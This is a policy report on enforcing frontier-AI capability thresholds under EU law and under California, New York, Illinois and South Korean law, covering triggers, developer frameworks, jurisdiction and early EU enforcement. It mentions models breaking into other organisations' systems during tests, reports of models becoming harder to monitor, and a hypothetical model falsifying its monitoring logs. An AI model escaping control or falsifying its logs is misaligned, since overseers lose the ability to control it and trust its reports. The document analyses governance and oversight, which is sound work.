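# Enforcing binding capability thresholds for frontier AI models across several jurisdictions

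## What a binding capability threshold is and who can enforce one

A binding capability threshold is a legal rule that triggers duties, limits or a ban once a dangerous ability of an artificial intelligence model reaches a stated level. Such abilities include helping to make biological weapons and breaking into computer systems. Lawmakers aim these rules at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which a small number of companies build, mostly in the United States and China. A threshold is binding if an authority can compel a company to respect it or punish the company for not doing so. Several companies publish their own thresholds, which have no legal force unless a law gives it to them.

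Enforcement is difficult because a company can train a model in one country, run it on servers in another and sell access in many more, while the victims of misuse may live elsewhere. Several governments can therefore claim authority over the same model without any of them having authority over everything that happens with it.

### The four parts of a threshold rule

A threshold rule needs a trigger, which brings a model under the law, and a test, which measures the model's capability. It also needs a consequence, which is what the company must do or stop doing once the test shows the stated level, and an authority, which makes the binding decision that the model has reached that level. Drink-driving law has the same four parts: driving on a public road is the trigger, the test measures alcohol in the breath, the consequence is losing the licence, and a court is the authority.

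Lawmakers can set some of these parts and leave others to the company. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the trigger at more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training and, for the heavier duties, also requires more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The company sets the test and the consequence by describing its assessment and promised precautions in a published safety framework. It also judges whether its model has crossed the threshold. If the company breaks its own framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

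### Compute, capability and revenue as triggers

A compute trigger applies a law to a model once the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it, each a single addition or multiplication, passes a set figure. A machine that performs a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to reach 10²⁶. California's count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a company cannot stay under the limit by splitting the work into stages.

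A capability trigger applies a law to a model based on what the model can do. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, included one. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a legal paper, quotes the order as covering models that perform at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This kind of trigger is much closer to what lawmakers care about, but it is an awkward way to decide which models a law covers, because a company has to evaluate a model before it can know whether the law requires an evaluation. For its reporting duties, the order itself used a placeholder compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

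Revenue triggers select companies, on the reasoning that rich firms can carry a regulatory burden that would ruin a small one. In California, a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations but has revenue below $500 million must still publish a basic report on each model and report serious incidents, but it has no duty to write capability thresholds. Legislators raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million during the bill's passage to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's original act defined a "large developer" as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computation, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended version uses California's revenue figure instead, according to Morrison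 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A laboratory with wealthy investors, a huge training budget and few customers would have been "large" under New York's old test but is not under the new one, which seems like a real gap. The California Legislature partly conceded the point in its findings, which accept that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary.

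The European Union's AI Act uses both capability and compute to decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators assess with benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption that it has high-impact capabilities. A model trained with less compute can still be in the category.

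New York and Illinois have copied California's trigger almost word for word. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date for that act too, though its duty to publish a safety framework begins only in 2028.

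South Korea's position is less clear. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP among the criteria for safety duties, along with state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Chambers and Partners' *Korea releases draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* places the compute figure in the draft decree, and Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry would finalise that draft largely unchanged. But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* records that the decree the president signed on 21 January omitted the draft's safety provisions. These accounts conflict, so the figure is best treated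 as the government's stated criterion, with an uncertain legal basis.

| Jurisdiction | Compute trigger | Other triggers | Who defines the dangerous level of capability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP | High-impact capabilities, or a Commission decision | The Act, in general terms; the Commission applies them | *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* |
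| California | Above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for framework duties | The developer | California Legislature |
| New York | Above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for framework duties | The developer | New York State Legislature |
| Illinois | Above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for framework duties | The developer | Illinois General Assembly |
| South Korea (accounts conflict) | About 10²⁶ FLOP | State-of-the-art technology; broad impact on fundamental rights | No stated level; the draft left further criteria to public notice | International Trade Administration; Chambers and Partners |

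### What a compute count misses

Lawmakers like compute thresholds because companies can measure compute, outsiders can check it, and developers can estimate it before training starts, so they know in advance whether the law will apply. Compute also gives some indication of danger, because capabilities tend to rise with it. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Errors can enter at both steps, and companies have a reason to stop just short of any number that has legal consequences.

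Algorithmic progress is the best-known problem, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ in two years, and would no longer exceed the American states' trigger even though its abilities were unchanged. A lower threshold only delays the problem. The EU's is ten times lower, so at the assumed rate a model with the same abilities would reach it about log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 years later.

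A model also uses computation after training, each time it answers (this is called inference). Letting it work longer on a hard problem, or try many approaches and keep the best, can improve the result considerably. The state definitions count only the computation used for training and later modifications. If two companies ran identical models, one giving each task a few seconds and the other several days, the trigger would apply equally to both, even if only one setup could complete a serious cyberattack.

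Distillation is a more direct way around the threshold. A developer uses a large model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar abilities, and the smaller one can fall far below 10²⁶. A&O Shearman notes that New York's original act also covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. The New York State Legislature's amended definition of a frontier model has no such clause. It adds up the computation behind modifications to an earlier model, which plausibly covers a fine-tuned copy, but on a plain reading it would not cover a new small model trained on a large one's outputs.

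A compute threshold can also cover too many models. Computing power gets cheaper, so an ordinary firm may one day be able to afford 10²⁶ operations for an unremarkable model. To avoid covering such models, the final text of SB 1047 added a minimum training cost of $100 million to the compute threshold. This replaced a clause in an earlier draft that would have widened the law over time by also covering any model that "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a 10²⁶ model of 2024.

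Compute thresholds are usually defended as a first filter that selects models for closer testing, with the tests then used to judge whether a model is dangerous. This reasonably answers the complaint that thresholds catch too many models, since the developer of a harmless model only has to complete some paperwork before the model passes. It is a much weaker answer for models below the threshold, because nobody is obliged to examine them further. In Europe, the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold. The three American states have no equivalent power, so a model below their 10²⁶ compute threshold is not a frontier model under their laws. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the exclusion of models under the compute threshold among the concessions that narrowed the bill.

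Much depends on who can change a threshold. The European Commission can amend its compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. California's Department of Technology will review the state's definitions every year from 2027, including whether outsiders can verify who is covered, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to adopt them.

### Thresholds that developers write for themselves

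Frontier companies set capability thresholds before any state required them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Safeguards must be in place before a High model is released. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do harm inside the company or if stolen.

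Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it would significantly help people with only basic technical training make and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do much greater damage. A model can cross CB-1 without reaching CB-2, and Anthropic's precautions depend on which threshold the model has crossed.

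All of these levels depend on questions that no test score can settle, such as how much help is "significant", how many systems are "many", and who decides whether those systems were well defended. Evaluators can report that a model completed a given share of tasks, but somebody still has to judge whether that share amounts to the level in the document. At present, the person making that judgment usually works for the developer.

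The three state laws make these documents legally binding by requiring a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover what all three laws call "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities. The developer chooses the level, the test and the response, but the thresholds must concern catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

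A developer can also materially change its framework without an official's approval under any of the three acts, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If tests in March put a new model above the company's own threshold, the text of the acts would allow the company to raise the threshold, release the model and publish its justification in April. To challenge this, the Attorney General would have to show that the justification was false or misleading, or that the new framework did not cover the topics the statute lists, which do not include a minimum standard of safety.

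The fines are small. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could be fined. The New York and Illinois legislation allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028, but the auditor only has to check whether the company has followed the rules on frameworks and reports, not measure what the model can do.

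The laws still have some value, because a company that quietly ignores its published threshold now risks a lawsuit rather than just embarrassment. A common complaint is that current laws bind companies to thresholds they set themselves. This is accurate for California, New York and Illinois, but less accurate for the EU, where the statute has its own concept of dangerous capability and a public body can apply it. Most countries have no binding rule on model developers at all.

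### The power to make a rule, to judge and to enforce

International lawyers split jurisdiction into three powers. A state can make rules about conduct, its courts can decide cases, and its officials can enforce the result by collecting a fine, seizing property or shutting something down. States have a good deal of freedom to make rules that reach beyond their borders if they have a genuine link to the conduct, but almost no freedom to send officials into another country to enforce them. Most of the difficulty with thresholds comes from this difference between the power to make rules and the power to enforce them abroad.

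Suppose a company trains a model in California, hosts it on servers in Ireland and sells it to users in Kenya. California has all three powers over the company: its legislature wrote the rule, its Attorney General can sue there, and its courts can reach the company's offices and money in the state. A court with jurisdiction over the company can also order it to act abroad, for example by switching off a server, but the court has no direct power over the server and relies on the company's fear of the court.

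The data centre is in Ireland, so Irish and EU law apply there, and an Irish court can give its operator orders without waiting for anyone in California. But the company may hold copies of the model elsewhere, and it could move the service to servers in another country in less time than the hearing takes.

Kenya, where the users and possibly the victims are, can pass a law on AI services offered to people there, and its courts can hear cases under it. But a judgment may achieve very little if the company has no office, staff or bank account in Kenya, because courts elsewhere generally refuse to collect another state's penalties. Kenya could tell local network operators to block the service, which would cut off every lawful user in the country and leave the model running for everyone else, including anyone attacking Kenyan systems from abroad.

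Some legislatures try to reach foreign developers through broad laws or local representatives. New York's act applies to frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so it covers a foreign company if New Yorkers use its model. In South Korea, a foreign AI company without a Korean office may have to appoint a domestic representative, which gives officials someone to serve papers on. According to the International Trade Administration, this applies if the company had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year, AI-service revenue of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or a million average daily users in the country. The ministry is generally deferring fines for the first year, except in cases of serious social harm.

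A government that cannot punish a foreign company can still deny it market access, and the threat is stronger when the market is more valuable. There is some dispute about what this pressure achieves. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, report an argument that AI rules have little effect abroad, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply the demanding paperwork only where the law requires it. The opposing view is that Europe's safety measures apply to the model itself, and since a separate model for each market would be expensive, the strictest large market sets the standard for the rest. The first argument seems right about disclosure rules, which a company can follow only where they apply, and the second about rules that force retraining, which change the product for everybody.

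Kenya's position is common. The same working paper, dated August 2026, covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer but are influential as markets or rule-makers. They must govern models built by companies they "cannot license or tax". The researchers read the primary legal texts and recorded each provision, or confirmed absence of one, on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas. However, only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI.

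Schwab and colleagues found that, outside the EU, no jurisdiction in their sample places a binding duty to evaluate on model developers. Prohibitions addressed how people use a system nearly four times as often as what it can do, so authorities must mostly wait for harm to occur. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on its own results. A count of provisions is a crude measure, since one strong statute can matter more than ten weak ones, and they describe their paper as a draft. They also note that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample. Those duties would still be difficult to enforce against a company in California.

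Governments could divide the three powers in four broad ways. In an overlapping (or polycentric) arrangement, several independent authorities regulate the same model under their own laws, with no higher authority over them. A coordination body sets common standards and reviews how its members apply them, but cannot force members to comply. Under mutual recognition, one regulator accepts another's tests, inspections or certificates in place of its own. Under a central mandate, a single authority decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its decision binds every participating jurisdiction.

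## The European Union's rules for the most capable models

*Article 88, EU AI Act* already gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models within the EU, so companies answer to one regulator instead of 27 national ones. The Commission leaves the daily work to a department called the AI Office. A national authority with concerns about a model can only ask the Commission to act.

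The duties on companies began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

### How a model enters the strictest category

The process normally starts when a provider, the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the EU market, reports its own model. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page in its online edition of the Act.

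The two weeks can also start earlier, when it becomes known that the model will meet the condition. *Recital 112*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, copied on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's site, explains that this is because companies plan large training runs and allocate the computing power well in advance. A company that reserves enough chips for 3 × 10²⁵ operations would probably have to notify the Commission before the model exists.

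When it notifies the Commission, the provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission rejects arguments that lack substance. A plausible candidate would be a failed training run, where a company used the compute but ended up with a model far behind the best ones.

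The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, whose independent experts advise it. The criteria are in an annex to the Act and include the model's size, its benchmark results and its number of users. A provider that disagrees must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and it needs reasons that have arisen since the decision.

One such reason could be that competitors have moved ahead. The European Commission describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with equivalent impact. A model could in principle leave the category because better ones had appeared, even if it was still just as able to help with an attack. The EU's category therefore depends partly on how a model compares with others, whereas a capability threshold in the strict sense would stay fixed.

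### What the provider must then do

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of these models. They must test each model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use. They must also record and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the physical infrastructure that hosts it. The article does not set a capability level at which a model becomes too dangerous to sell.

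The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies most of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must still meet the Act's obligations. *Article 55, EU AI Act* requires a provider that neither follows the Code nor complies with a European technical standard to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

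A signatory to the Code must write a safety framework, evaluate each model before release and give the AI Office a report on it, as Christoph (2026) outlines in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*. It must also report serious incidents, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. In February 2026, Christoph noted that the criteria for a serious incident were still partly unspecified.

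In its framework, each signatory sets its own capability thresholds, which the Code calls systemic risk tiers. Every signatory must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one above any the model has reached.

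The provider then writes acceptance criteria, which explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. In an invented example for cyberattacks, a tier 1 model can exploit known flaws with a person guiding it, a tier 2 model can find new flaws in well-defended software with some expert help, and a tier 3 model can break into a hardened network alone. The provider might accept the risk of a tier 2 model if the provider blocks suspicious users and guards the model against theft, but refuse to release a tier 3 model even with all its current safeguards.

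A new model might then score near the top of tier 2. The Code requires a safety margin because tests can understate what a model can do and safeguards can fail, so the company may have to treat the model as if it were in tier 3. If the risk is unacceptable under the company's criteria, the company has to add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then assess the risk again.

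The provider still sets the boundaries between tiers, as developers do in California. But a Californian developer mainly has to follow its own document, while a signatory has to justify its criteria, and the AI Office can find them inadequate. The Code also requires independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the provider searched and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter a good deal, since Christoph describes the pool of qualified evaluators as thin.

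Most frontier developers are outside the EU, so Article 54 requires them to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they offer a model there. This applies to any foreign provider of a model with systemic risk, including one that publishes the model's weights. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

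The representative may be a small compliance firm with no access to the model or to the provider's money. Collecting a fine could therefore still depend on whether the provider has assets in Europe or wants to keep selling there.

### From an information request to a sales ban

The Commission has four main enforcement powers over providers. In the table, the details on information requests come from an article on the legal-news site Mondaq, and the rest come from the European Commission's *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* pages.

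| Power | What can start it | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | A need to check compliance; a complaint from a business that builds on the model can supply the grounds | Demand documents and answers by a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Insufficient answers, or a systemic risk that needs investigating, particularly after a panel alert | Test the model or appoint independent experts to do so |
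| Measures (Article 93) | The Commission considers them necessary and appropriate; for mitigation measures, an evaluation must have raised serious concern | Require compliance, mitigation, restricted sale, withdrawal or recall |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, which includes obstructing any of the steps above | Up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

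The Commission does not have to use these powers in a fixed order. It can investigate a systemic risk without first receiving an inadequate reply to a request for information, and the text on restriction and withdrawal does not require a prior evaluation, though a withdrawal would be hard to defend in court without one.

The scientific panel, which has 60 members, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that it suspects poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert can lead the Commission to classify the model as a systemic risk or to evaluate it. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. Under the Act, the Commission "may" take any of these steps but is not required to.

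The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, lets the Commission demand access to source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it when it evaluates a model. This can include every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must not use technical limits to hamper the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, which the provider could otherwise use to train its next model to pass the tests.

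When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the past 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, perhaps because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" measures from a provider, and a provider that refuses can face a fine. The AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission makes a request. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter.

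The implementing regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission must also find, at first sight, that the provider has infringed the Act, so a dangerous model whose provider had followed every rule might not qualify. The order would cover only the EU market, and the model could keep running elsewhere.

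Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The 3% limit exceeds the €15 million limit once turnover passes €500 million, so for the largest developers the maximum fine rises with turnover. It is far higher than California's fixed maximum of $1 million per violation, but whether it would deter a developer depends on how much a delayed release costs.

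### The first months of enforcement

The Commission probably first used these powers on 24 August 2026, though sources disagree. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, who works for a firm that represents providers in the EU. It was a Monday, which fits Euractiv's report on 26 August, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission had acted "this week". Mondaq gives 29 August, but this cannot be right, because Euractiv and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had both reported the requests on 26 August. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, which she published the following weekend, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of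 companies using new AI powers* (2026).

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission's safety questions covered how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. As she described them, the questions were about precautions, not whether any model has reached a dangerous level of capability.

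A second set of questions concerned copyright and training data. Euractiv and Mondaq both report that more than 30 companies received these questions. News reports often apply that figure to safety and copyright requests together, which makes the safety exercise sound larger than it may have been. Virkkunen said that only some developers of the most advanced models had received safety questions, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with several. The number that received safety questions is not public.

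The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but Borak reported that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a German-language agency report. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

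Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions about those incidents to October. Quite possibly, neither company received safety questions in August, since Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying on 1 September that the Commission was "in close contact" with both.

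In a follow-up request, the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

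Some coverage, including IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查* in mid-October, wrongly called this a formal investigation. In early December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. No evaluation, order or fine has become public.

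The law may be one obstacle to enforcement. The lawyer Stijn Huijts argues that the Act generally does not cover models still in internal testing, but Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Enforcement is also politically difficult because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

Four months from the first letters to a possible formal case is slow for frontier AI, though not for a competition regulator. A developer may well have replaced the model in question before the Commission finishes reviewing the information about it.

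The Commission's power to compel an answer is also a little weaker than it looks. Mätzler notes that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91, but Euractiv says that if a recipient doesn't reply, the Commission sends a second request before turning to a fine.

### Whether companies extend EU compliance worldwide

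The EU's influence on companies abroad could go well beyond its formal powers. Anu Bradford, a law professor, uses the term "Brussels effect" to describe how companies that want to sell in Europe adopt European rules everywhere. In her account, this requires a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, consumers who cannot easily move away to escape them, and a product that is expensive to make in several versions.

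Frontier models meet the last condition only in part. Rules that force developers to retrain a model tend to spread beyond the EU, because the model itself is hard to vary by country. Developers can limit paperwork to the EU, and they can also easily vary filters, identity checks and monitoring by country, because these operate outside the model.

Christoph thinks the paperwork could also spread to other countries if it were cheap to reuse. A company preparing its first safety report under the Code can write it for Europe alone or in a form that other regulators could accept. If the second option costs less than writing a separate report for every country, companies will choose it without any other government having to copy EU law. He expects this to work best in countries that import AI. Countries that want to build it may prefer their own tests, even if they cost more, because testing builds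 local expertise.

He proposes a standard summary for every evaluation. It would state which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had and how they tried to draw out its abilities. It would also list the statistical tests they used and the dangers they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge whether the evaluation was good enough for its own purposes. The proposal would not make everyone use the same tests, since different methods can find different risks.

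The plan is sensible, but it describes what might happen if the EU made certain choices. When Christoph wrote, a regulator in Ottawa or Singapore had no agreed method for simply reusing an evaluation made for the AI Office. A common format also doesn't commit regulators to the same decisions, since Australian regulators could read the same summary as the AI Office and set a different threshold, or have no power to act on it.

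However, companies can respond to demanding rules by releasing products in Europe later or not at all. After questions from the Irish data-protection regulator, Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about two months later than in most of the world. In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back new AI features in the EU because of the bloc's competition rules for large platforms. A month later, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama model there, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment.

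These cases show that large American companies will temporarily withhold products from 450 million consumers when they consider the legal burden too great. Bard and Apple's features both arrived eventually, so delay seems to be a more common response than permanent absence. None of the cases involved the AI Act's duties on systemic risk, which had not yet taken effect.

Delayed European releases are a particular problem for a safety rule. A company that sells a model everywhere except Europe has few obligations to the EU for that model, yet somebody outside Europe can still use it to attack a European hospital. This is less of a problem for most consumer goods, because a dangerous toaster sold in Texas does not endanger people in France.

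Neither view has been cleanly tested yet. A good test would be a case in which the Commission required a change to a frontier model and the company had to choose between changing it worldwide, making a European version or leaving the EU market. Even the safety frameworks are weak evidence of European influence. The leading American companies were publishing them before the Code existed, so the influence may have run more from the companies to EU law than the other way.

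### The objection that providers report on themselves

In the autumn of 2026, civil-society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders. Their complaint, as Uuk summarises it, is that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much compute a company has used and what its evaluations found. They also want the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary.

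The complaint that providers police themselves is fair at nearly every step. The provider counts its own compute and notifies the Commission. It runs or commissions the tests, defines the risk tiers, judges whether the risk is acceptable and reports its own incidents. A company that undercounted its compute might never enter the strictest category, and one that tested a model carelessly could honestly report that it had found nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported the July incidents to the Commission themselves, before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

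The Commission comes closest to replying when it describes how it will find out what providers leave out. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) points to the scientific panel and to a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who will support testing. It also announces a confidential tool for whistleblowers at AI companies and a channel for businesses that build on a model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. The Commission has also sought outside contractors for technical help with safety, including evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

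Whistleblowers are probably the most valuable of these for checking compute, since an engineer who worked on a training run knows roughly how large it was. Evaluations are better for checking claims about capability, and the July regulation gives the Commission enough access to do them properly. False or misleading answers to an information request can also lead to a fine.

Income tax works similarly. People declare what they earn, and the authorities audit a small share of them. Self-declaration is tolerable there because people know that audits happen. The Commission has the legal power to audit a frontier model but has not yet publicly done so.

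## American state laws and the dispute over federal pre-emption

No American authority has the Commission's role. Congress has passed no safety law for frontier models, so the binding rules come from California, New York and Illinois, and each state enforces its own act without consulting the others. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, says Connecticut also has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal risk reporting. The United States therefore has overlapping regimes within one country. This arrangement is unusual because a higher authority, the federal government, could replace the state rules with its own, but it has not yet done so.

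### What the three acts require

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the acts as sharing one template, with the same compute and revenue triggers. With each new model, every covered developer must publish a report stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer, one with revenue above $500 million, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the unredacted text for five years.

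The acts differ mainly in their deadlines, filings and audits:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
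| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Who can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but not what its models can do. It differs from a licence because neither act lets officials refuse it on the ground that a model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid share of the state's administrative costs.

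New York's office has an advantage over its counterparts because the state legislature gave it general power to make rules under the act. It can add reporting and publication requirements without new legislation, but this power probably does not extend to banning a model.

Illinois relies more on outside auditors. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on site. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether safety staff have real authority.

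All three acts require smaller developers to report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clauses for failing to report apply only to large developers.

### What one developer must file after one incident

Suppose engineers at a large Californian developer discover at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that a model has been falsifying the logs they use to monitor it. The behaviour did not arise in a test designed to provoke it, and it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. All three acts count this as a critical safety incident, even though nobody has been hurt.

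| Deadline | Where the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m., only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York's office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Illinois's emergency agency and its Attorney General |
| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services |

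The reports would be almost identical, each giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. The developer's lawyers might still argue about when the time limit for reporting began. In Illinois, it begins when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's text mentions both that moment and the company's own later determination, without making clear which one governs.

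A large developer must send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. A material change to its safety framework would also start the 30-day publication deadline. If the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice and the incident counts as serious there, it must also report to the AI Office.

If the company made no report, it could be fined up to $1 million in each state for a first violation, or $3 million in total. None of the acts lets an official suspend the model while the states investigate. The company decides whether to keep using it, subject to any commitments in its own framework.

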